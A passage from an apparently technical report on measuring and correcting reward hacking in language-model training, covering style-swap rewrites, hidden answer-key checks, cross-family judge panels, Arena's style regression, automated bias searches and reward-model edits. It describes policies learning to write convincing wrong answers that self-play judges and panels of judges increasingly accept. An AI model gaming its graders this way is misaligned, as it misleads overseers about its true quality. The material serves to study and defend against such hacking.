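Two of the four versions are rewrites and two are originals, so anything the rewriter changes besides style can affect the result. Some of these side effects cancel in the average. If the grader takes 0.2 off both rewrites because of the rewriter's phrasing, their scores fall to 1.4 and 0.9. The style effect is then 0.4 for the old content and 0.9 for the new, but the average is still 0.65. A large difference between the two effects may therefore mean that the rewriter is changing more than style.

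Side effects of rewriting don't cancel if they differ between the two directions. A strong rewriter may correct mistakes while putting an old answer into the new style. If that adds 0.2 to the score, the style part rises to 0.75 and the content part falls to 0.05. Dropping details while shortening a new answer into the old style would have the same effect if it lowered the score by 0.2. Both errors make the gain look more like hacking than it is. An incomplete rewrite makes it look less like hacking than it is. If the rewriter makes only half of the style change, the two rewrites score 1.3 and 1.45, and the style part shrinks to about 0.33.

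*RATE* (2024), a method for measuring what reward models respond to, deals with imperfect rewriting by using rewrites of rewrites. In a style swap, the developer would rewrite each original into the other style and back, then score the result in place of the original, so that all four versions have passed through the rewriter. This removes side effects that every rewrite shares, but it doesn't fix rewrites that only partly change the style.

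Using several rewriters also helps, since their side effects should differ. A rewriter from the grader's own family is a poor choice because its habits may earn extra reward. A version of the test that takes less work has one model rewrite both the old and new answers into a third style. *Personalized RewardBench* similarly had a Qwen model vary the vocabulary and syntax of every response. If the new policy's advantage survives the rewrite, it probably comes from content, but if it disappears, it came either from style or from real differences that the rewriter removed.

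The developer should also check that the content stayed the same. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of bias in judges, describes a strict way to do this for short answers. The researchers first collected a model's natural response to a question, then had GPT-4.1 write two given answers in that style, with each answer between tags. They checked that the two versions were identical outside the tags and that the surrounding text didn't reveal the answer. A letter or a piece of advice has no single short answer to tag, so a person would have to compare the versions claim by claim.

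One can also estimate the effect of style without rewriting anything. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which concerns judges of research ideas, trains a small model to label how an idea is presented, for example as verbose, and to instruct the judge not to reward that presentation. Comparing scores with and without this instruction gives a rough estimate of how much the presentation affected the score. The method covers only styles the labeler recognizes, and it works only if the judge follows the instruction.

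### A check the grader never sees

A developer can more easily see reward diverge from quality by also measuring something that plays no part in the reward. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) did this for self-play, in which a model trains on its own judgments of its own answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math problems, then accepted or rejected each one without seeing the correct answer. Zhou paired the accepted and rejected answers for DPO. After two rounds, Zhou checked the model's final answers to 1,319 new problems against the correct ones, which were never shown to the judge or used in training.

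| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted (one run) | 65.1% | 90.6% |

After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers although only 20% were correct, a gap of 74 points. The gap was already 51 points before training, because the judge accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Self-play widened the gap by about 23 points without improving accuracy. In runs of five rounds, measured on a smaller set of problems, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

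The gap has a simple formula. If $a$ is the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

Before training, this gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so there is little room for this kind of hacking when the policy is usually right. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a rigid format without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after self-play was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model started at 89%, the judge was slightly too strict.

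To check that the judge caused the inflation, Zhou ran an "oracle control", the same training with exact match to the correct answer as the reward. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the acceptance rate rose by 14 points in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat. With exact match, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy changed by less than one point, so DPO alone didn't produce the inflation.

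This is strong evidence for premise 4, that reward can rise while quality doesn't, but much weaker evidence about style. Zhou concludes that the new errors are errors of substance, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic. Their shorter length rules out padding, but a short answer can also sound more certain, and Zhou didn't vary the tone while holding the content fixed.

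Whether hacking appears also depends on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer who tried a setup once and saw no hacking could have been lucky.

### When there is no answer key

The hidden check needs problems with known answers. Without them, a judge can sometimes serve as the check if it has to solve the problem before comparing answers. When Qwen3-4B was told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view.

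A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems, so an independent judge should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. Accepting 71.9% means that the policy's answer was influencing the judge's own. For the training reward, Zhou also used a version of this judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

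Having the judge write its own solution first fails if the judge can't do the task. On programming problems, this made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse but helped an 8-billion-parameter one. The method also requires a final answer that either matches or doesn't. A condolence letter has no such answer, and style probably influences graders most on tasks of that kind. For those tasks, the hidden check has to come from readers who don't know which policy wrote each response.

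A hidden check can also show that a grader isn't being exploited. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO and a much larger Qwen-based judge, whose scores they had adjusted to behave like probabilities. They logged whether each of 25,600 training answers was correct but kept that information out of the reward. The average reward stayed four to six points below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training on the answer key (76.9%). Training with random rewards gave 72.8%, so reinforcement learning alone hadn't produced the gain.

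The company that built the judge ran that experiment, with one run per reward. The policy also answered most of the test problems correctly at the start, which left less room for undeserved reward. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the average reward was 0.28 while only 17% of answers were correct. We would expect such a gap from Zhou's formula, but the judge didn't accept a growing share of wrong answers.

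Checks based on correct answers have another advantage when style is the concern. Frick and colleagues studied which benchmarks for reward models best predict how people will rate the policies trained with those models. After they adjusted people's ratings for style, benchmarks based on correct answers predicted the ratings just as well as before, while those based on human preferences did slightly worse.

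### Graders from other families

A developer can also have graders from unrelated families compare the old and new policies. Reward models score on different scales, so it makes sense to compare how often each grader prefers the new policy's answer. Suppose the training grader prefers it 70% of the time and unrelated graders prefer it 55% of the time. The gap could come from a preference shared across the training grader's family, or from that grader's particular errors, which training against any grader tends to exploit. A second grader from the same family that wasn't used in training helps distinguish these explanations. If it also prefers the new policy's answer about 70% of the time, the family probably shares the preference. If it does so about 55% of the time, the policy has mostly exploited quirks of one grader. Awuni and colleagues' method of comparing judges on the same candidate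 also applies here.

Agreement between model families is less informative than it seems. Zhou gave the answers from the self-play experiment to judges that were not used in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
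| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Training against a Qwen judge made wrong answers more acceptable to Llama and Gemma as well. The table shows the mildest of three runs. Across the three runs, the share of wrong answers that all three model families accepted rose on average from 43.6% to 65.1%.

Three judges with independent errors would all accept about 47% of the wrong answers after self-play, the product of their separate rates. The actual figure was 55.2% because some answers are convincing to all of them. Imagine two judges that each accept 90% of convincing wrong answers and 10% of unconvincing ones. If half of the wrong answers are convincing, each judge accepts 50%. Independent judges would both accept 25%, but these two both accept (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%. More generally, if $s$ measures how convincing a wrong answer is, and judge $i$ accepts it with a probability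 $q_i(s)$ that rises with $s$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i q_i(s)\Big] \;\ge\; \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[q_i(s)\big]$$

A policy that learns to write more convincing wrong answers therefore gets more of them accepted by the whole panel. When Zhou rewarded the policy only for answers that all three families accepted, accuracy didn't change, but the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, that share rose from 56% to 85%.

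These shared errors concern arithmetic, but graders can also share a bias about style, as Fein and colleagues found with text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. If unrelated graders reject a gain, that is strong evidence against it, but they may confirm a gain only because they have the same bias.

### Tracking resemblance during training

To find out which model family's style a policy is moving toward, a developer can save copies of the policy during training and have each one answer the same prompts. For open models, Fein and colleagues' likelihood-based measure of typicality shows how far each copy has moved toward each family. A classifier trained to recognize the families works for both open and closed models because it needs only their text.

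The likelihood measure changes gradually, while a classifier's predictions can stay the same for a long time and then change within a few steps. A classifier can only attribute text to models in its training data, so that data should include the starting policy and several families with no link to the grader. Researchers should examine formatting separately from wording, because a policy can adopt one family's headings without its vocabulary.

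Resemblance can grow for good reasons as well as through hacking, as answer length shows in two of the experiments above. In Zhou's Gemma runs, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40 and 44% in the three runs where hacking inflated acceptance, and ended at 12% and 23% in the other two. In the experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor, answers grew from 837 tokens to 1,056 under the judge's reward, but they also grew to 1,049 when the answer key was the reward. The judge's preference for length therefore can't have been the reason. Longer reasoning had helped the policy reach correct answers.

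The best control for this test is therefore a second training run with the answer key as its reward. If, across several runs of each kind, only those with a grader move toward Claude's style, the grader is the likely cause, which would be evidence for premise 3. The test is limited to tasks with checkable answers, and the grader could have a different effect on other tasks.

### Regression on style features

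A regression can adjust for style without any rewriting. Chatbot Arena uses one for its rankings, and LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site at the time, introduced it in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. It adds differences in style to the usual Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

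Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is how much voters respond to that feature. The first version had four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The length feature is the difference in length divided by the total length, $(\ell_A-\ell_B)/(\ell_A+\ell_B)$, so a 20-token gap gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

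The same regression works for a grader's choices between an old and a new policy. Suppose the grader prefers the new policy's answers 65% of the time, which is 0.62 in log odds. The new policy's answers are twice as long as the old policy's, so $z$ is 0.33, and the fitted $\gamma$ for length is 1.2. Length then explains 0.4 of the 0.62. The remaining 0.22 gives an estimated preference of about 55% for answers of equal length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates on the same principle.

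On Chatbot Arena, length mattered much more than the other three features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that the method only finds associations. An answer that reasons step by step may be both longer and more accurate, and the regression can attribute part of the accuracy to length. The method also can't isolate the effect of a habit that never varies within a policy. If every new answer has headers and no old answer does, you can't tell from the data whether the grader prefers the headers or something else about the new policy.

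Arena, as the site is now called, later tested a version of the adjustment that also accounts for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. A Gemini model sorts tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. With this version, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to "roast" them. Those users wanted the tone as part of the answer, but a general adjustment would discount it as style.

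Arena still uses style control in 2026, according to its *FAQ*, and counts only votes that people cast before they see the models' names. But the effects of style depend on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the web search ranking returned to the formula without style control in August 2025, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. The ranking described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

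Arena now corrects for something close to family preference. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary conversations in which two randomly chosen models write the next reply. Voters favored models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for this to its regression. People may prefer a conversation to continue in the same style, or models may follow up better on text from a model made by the same company. Either way, a policy that imitates the style of the earlier replies could gain votes from people.

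None of these features covers sentence rhythm, stock openings, hedging or favorite words, though these may be what graders respond to in a family's style. LMArena's published ranking code accepts any measured difference between two answers, so a developer could add a measure of how typical each answer is of the favored family. But this measure might again mix style with quality, because text typical of a capable model may also be better text.

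### Searching for unknown biases

The methods so far need a style or family to test, and a developer may not know what to look for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have language models do the looking. One model reads sampled responses with their rewards and suggests features that seem to earn more. Another rewrites responses to add or remove each feature with as few other changes as possible. The strength of a bias is the average difference in reward:

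$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\big]$$

where $y_{A=1}$ is the version with feature $A$ and $y_{A=0}$ the version without it. A strong general model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same pairs. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model scores it higher and the judge prefers the version without it. The search keeps the most promising features, asks for variations on them, and repeats.

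Wang and colleagues applied this method to Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, on 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases across seven of them. On new prompts, with three rewriters from different companies, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. Both versions in each pair are rewrites, so side effects that all rewrites share mostly cancel.

The reward model's strangest bias was toward triple spaces between words in answers about politics, which nobody would have thought to test. A typing error in one sampled response led the search to features such as misspellings and repeated words, which lowered the reward, and then to extra spaces, which raised it. Another candidate, the use of unsourced quotations from officials when users asked about events that never happened, led the researchers to test invented details more generally. Adding such details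 raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time. Because this bias is about content, a policy could exploit it in any style.

The search can miss biases. Wang and colleagues planted artificial ones, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure" or "Certainly", and found that the search worked worst when almost all or almost none of the sampled responses had the feature. A rare habit of the favored family could therefore escape notice. The search may also find a bias that a policy never learns, such as one toward triple spaces between words, which few policies ever produce.

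The judge is the greater limitation when testing for family style. If the reward model and Claude, as the judge, both overrate Claude's style, the judge won't prefer responses without a feature of that style, and the search will discard the feature. A developer could have judges from several model families, or people, make the final choice. The search could also start from responses by the old and new policies and suggest features that became more common during training. That would connect the reward model's biases to a change in the policy.

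### Inferring a model's teacher from its style

People outside a company can't compare checkpoints or rerun the grader, so some have used the published model's text to guess what it learned from. In 2025 iAfrica reported such a guess about R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. The developer Sam Paech found that its phrasing resembled that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI models' output to training on Gemini's. Another developer thought the model's written reasoning looked like Gemini's. DeepSeek's earlier V3 had sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, and OpenAI had told the Financial Times that it had linked DeepSeek to distillation.

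Resemblance alone can't prove that DeepSeek trained on Gemini's text, though it may well have. KnowTechie points out in its account of the same reports that the internet is full of AI-generated text, so a developer can pick up another model's phrases without collecting them on purpose. A model can come to call itself ChatGPT in the same way. Two models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same third model, or because their developers rewarded similar answers. If the claim about favored styles is right, a grader's scores could even lead a policy to sound like Gemini without any training on Gemini's text.

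Suppose 90% of models trained on Gemini's text come to resemble Gemini, and 30% of other models do too. If an investigator initially thought there was a 50% chance that a model was trained on Gemini's text, seeing the resemblance should raise that estimate to 75%, which still leaves considerable doubt. Account records, like those behind Anthropic's accusations, are better evidence of where data came from.

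A developer can find out where its model's resemblance to the favored model comes from by comparing copies saved during training. If the resemblance appears while the model trains on example answers, the examples are the likely source. If it appears only during reinforcement learning, the developer should check whether the grader favors the style itself or whether better answers happen to come in that style.

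### An order for running the tests

The cheapest tests need no training, and the most expensive are worth running only if the others have raised a suspicion. A developer could proceed like this:

1. **Before training, prepare the hidden check.** Save the starting policy, and set aside problems that a program can check. For open-ended prompts, arrange for readers to compare answers without knowing which policy wrote them. Report results by category, because Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's weakest category tends to predict the trained policy's ratings better than its average does.
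2. **Test the grader on the starting policy's own answers.** Sample many answers per prompt and select the grader's favorite. Zhou did this with 16 programs for each of 120 problems. Selection raised the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. On the same samples, check whether reward rises with resemblance to any family among answers to the same prompt, and run the automated search for other biases.
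3. **Record quality and style throughout training.** Log the hidden check without letting it affect the reward, and measure length, formatting and resemblance to each family at every saved copy. Repeat the run with several seeds, and where possible with an answer key as the reward. Draw new prompts from time to time, since no fixed test set can catch every way to exploit a grader.
4. **If reward rises faster than quality, change the grader.** Score the old and new policies with a second grader from the same family and with several from unrelated ones. A regression on style features can use the same comparisons at almost no extra cost.
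5. **Swap the styles.** Take a few hundred prompts, use at least two rewriters, and include the favored family's style and an unrelated one.
6. **Ask readers about the style itself.** Show them the same content in the old and new styles. If they prefer the new style about as strongly as the grader does, the style has earned its reward. If they are indifferent or prefer the old one, the style part of the gain is reward hacking.

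## Correcting the reward, and how one correction can create another bias

If these tests show that a grader overvalues a style, the developer can try to correct it. Researchers have done this by editing a trained reward model, retraining it on new pairs, or subtracting a penalty from its scores. Each method can reduce the bias it targets, but it is harder to show that the bias hasn't moved to another feature, because training still favors whatever the corrected reward overvalues.

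### Removing a direction from a reward model

Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, called activations. Fein and colleagues look for the direction in these activations that corresponds to an unwanted feature. They take responses with and without the feature, average the activations of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1:

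$$p = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The direction $p$ is called a linear probe. The second formula removes the part of a response's activations $h$ that lies along $p$, without retraining the reward model. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes all of that part, and a smaller $\alpha$ leaves some of it. Most reward models calculate the score as a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ plus a constant, so the edit changes the score by $-\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. If the reward model had rewarded the feature, responses with more of it see their scores drop more.

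For length, the pairs were the concise and padded answers to school mathematics problems. The probe also worked on other text, reducing the correlation between length and the older DeBERTa model's scores on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. For expressed uncertainty, the pairs differed only in whether the answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". After the edit, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly and scored hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked wrongly, which is how an informative hedge should work. A third probe targeted position bias in lists of options and reduced it in three of the five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the edits and at least 69.3% after each of them.

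Fein and colleagues used the edited models for best-of-N selection with 64 candidates, but did not train a policy with them. On general instructions, the length probe cut the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five reward models. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

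The right strength of correction differs between reward models. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the label a reward model preferred tracked that model's own accuracy. For the larger Qwen-based model, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but setting $\alpha$ to 1.5 reduced it to almost zero. For Skywork's Llama-based model, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 because it removed useful information from the model's preferences about confidence.

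### Why a model's style may resist removal

Fein and colleagues argue against a linear fix for model style, partly because style overlaps with content and partly because it may earn reward for different reasons on different prompts. Their main experiments include no probe for style. They did try one for sycophancy, but it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones.

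A probe can fail to correct a style bias when the bias varies between prompts. As a made-up example, suppose a model family's style raises the reward by 0.4 on programming questions and by nothing on letters, and the reward model represents the style along two perpendicular directions, one for each kind of prompt. A probe built from equal numbers of each kind points halfway between the two directions. Removing the probe's direction leaves a bonus of 0.2 on programming questions and creates a penalty of 0.2 on letters, so the bias averages zero but remains on both kinds of prompt.

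Li and colleagues similarly found that, for preference leakage, only separate corrections for each kind of situation helped much. Zhu and colleagues shifted every score that an overrated model received, so they did not have to describe the style.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on preference pairs in which only the rejected response had the unwanted feature. To make these pairs, they took existing ones where neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data varied.

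Averaged across the five features studied, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1), and slightly for length (3.4). It rose for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen structured answers about as often as people did, so training them to avoid structure moved them away from human preferences.

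Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only reward models, not policies trained with them. Their method could also affect family preference. In every new pair, GPT-4o rewrote only the losing response, so a reward model might learn to score GPT-4o's style lower. A developer could avoid this by having the same model rewrite the winning response too, without adding the feature.

### Newer edits, tested on trained policies

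In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measure how closely the activation of each neuron in a reward model tracks five features: length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words shared with the question. They then fix the most closely related neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values whenever the model scores a response.

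They used two small reward models, each with and without the edit, to choose DPO pairs for a Llama and a Gemma policy. The edit raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and the policies' answers stayed about as long as before. The ordinary win rate fell in one combination, and the score on MT-Bench, another test of chat quality, fell slightly in two, although the paper's abstract describes gains without trade-offs. In every combination, a plain length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate more than the edit did but lowered the ordinary win rate.

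*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) changes only the weights $w$ that turn activations into a score. This is mathematically the same kind of edit as the probe, because removing a direction from the activations changes a weighted sum in the same way as removing it from the weights. The main difference is that BiasReducer prepares corrections for several features in advance and chooses among them for each new dataset. It ranks the corrections by how strongly the reward varies with each feature and how much each correction would change the scores, so it doesn't need data on which responses people prefer.

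Averaged over five reward models, BiasReducer raised accuracy by 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, 18.0 points on a set of human votes where style and preference conflict, and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. Gains on tests like the hard part of RM-Bench need careful interpretation, because the plainer answer there is always right and a reward model that simply penalized style would do well. Shinoda and colleagues' results show this happening with an older length correction, which raised one reward model's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard part but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy part, where the better answer also has the richer style, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

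Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with GRPO, one using a Mistral-based reward model before the edit and the other using the same model after it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting policy) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
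| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting policy) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edited reward produced shorter, less flattering answers of equal or better quality. The table has no column for confidence, although BiasReducer can correct that feature too. The quality scores also come from one judge, which may itself be biased toward certain styles.

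### Combining graders from several families

Another approach is to average the scores of graders built on different model families. If one of three graders gives its own family's style a bonus of 0.3 and the others are neutral, the average bonus is 0.1. Averaging does not reduce a preference that all three share.

Fein and colleagues' measurements of typicality suggest how an ensemble of their five reward models would behave. The five models' scores have correlations between −0.18 and 0.14 with how typical a text is of Llama-2-13B. These average −0.03, so an ensemble would mostly cancel them. All five models' scores correlate positively with how typical a text is of Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.26 on average. If a developer averaged the ranks that each reward model gave the responses, the combined ranking would correlate with that typicality at 0.26 or more, because averaging also cancels noise that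 the reward models don't share.

Fein and colleagues point out that ensembles cannot pick out and remove a particular feature. They cite Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. In Zhou's experiment with a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, the policy learned to write wrong answers that all three accepted, which suggests that mixing model families may not prevent reward hacking either.

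### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a correction for one bias shifts training toward another. They demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, and subtracting a penalty for length:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8, with four runs for each value.

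| Measurement after training | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and did not change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have thought it had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

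Confidence probably rose because the length penalty discourages hedging. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" takes about 12 tokens, so at $\lambda = 8$ it lowers the reward by about one point. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, and the penalty adds to that.

The reason accuracy fell is less clear. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy dropped by 15 points, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. The penalty may also have made the policy leave out reasoning that had helped it answer. Lamparth and colleagues tested one policy with one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with other policies or reward models.

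Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, though there was reason to expect that it would. In 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, replies that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favor endorsement.

### Why a fixed test set can't identify a real fix

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy trained with the corrected reward to the policy trained with the original one.

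| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful fix | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of responses by other models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful fix from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. The proof uses a simple artificial case:

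1. Describe every response by three numbers: length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters to people, but the reward model adds up all three.
2. Correct the reward model by removing length, so that the reward is confidence plus quality.
3. Choose a test set in which the three numbers vary independently. On this set the correction looks perfect, because the reward no longer depends on length and its dependence on confidence is the same as before.
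4. Take four starting policies that differ only in how length, confidence and quality go together in their own responses, and train each with the original and the corrected reward.

In this setup, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by $-\rho_{LC}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\rho_{LQ}/\beta$, where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting policy's responses. With $\beta$ at 1, the four policies could be:

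| Policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length helps if a policy's longer answers tend to be worse, because the reward was lowering quality, and hurts if they tend to be better. The test set can't be used to tell which is true, because it consists of other responses. Even knowing the true quality of every test response wouldn't help, since the responses and their true scores are the same in all four cases.

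In the paper's version, policies B and C have a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls. The table reverses the sign to match the training experiment. The proof holds for either sign because the definition counts any change in another unwanted feature as contamination, even a reduction. This seems too strict, because a correction that improved quality and also reduced a second bias would count as contaminated.

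Tests that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores, which a correction can cause by accident. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. In the earlier example of a style with a 10% starting share and a bonus of 0.2, doubling the scores at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the final share from 45% to 86%. GRPO largely cancels a change of scale when it divides by the standard deviation.

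The proof shows that a fixed test set can mislead, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also assumes that the test responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do, a developer who knows $\beta$ can weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what training would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy mostly writes responses that the starting policy almost never wrote.

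### Testing on the trained policy's own answers

The remedy is to train the same starting policy once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then measure quality and every listed feature in both sets of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements identify the correct outcome. This half of the proof is almost true by definition, because the same measurements define the outcomes. In practice, a developer would count only changes larger than the noise. Best-of-N selection or a short training run can replace full training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting policies of different ancestry and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

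They applied part of this test to a published length correction by Huang and colleagues. With all prompts pooled, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers on general instructions, and three of them were more biased than before the correction. Selecting answers with the corrected reward models raised the length-controlled win rate for two of them and lowered it for two others.

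Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting rewards learned from preferences, and none reported the evidence needed to show a successful fix. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of those the evidence comes from the review's own new tests. One of the two is the probe by Fein and colleagues, whose work shares authors with the review. Twelve of the other 25 reported better answers under the corrected reward but didn't report its effect on a stated list of other unwanted features. The rest didn't measure quality in this way. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting answers were.

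The test depends on knowing which features to track and which of them are unwanted, so passing it doesn't rule out a bias that nobody listed. It also needs a measure of true quality, which is hardest to get for the open-ended tasks where developers rely most on graders. It compares only averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on some questions and too cautious on others. It also doesn't flag a shift toward a feature that is partly useful, as length often is, because such a feature counts as relevant to quality.

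This limitation is serious for family style, which may consist of many habits too subtle to list. A developer could add Fein and colleagues' typicality measure to the list as a catch-all, although it mixes style with content.

### A hypothetical case: penalizing a family's headings

The following case is hypothetical, because none of the experiments in this section tracked a family's style after a correction. Suppose a grader gives a bonus of 0.4 for the favored family's formatting (headings and bullet points) and 0.2 for its wording (a warm tone and stock phrases). A policy uses the formatting in half of its answers and the wording in half, independently of each other, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The developer then adds a penalty that exactly cancels the formatting bonus.

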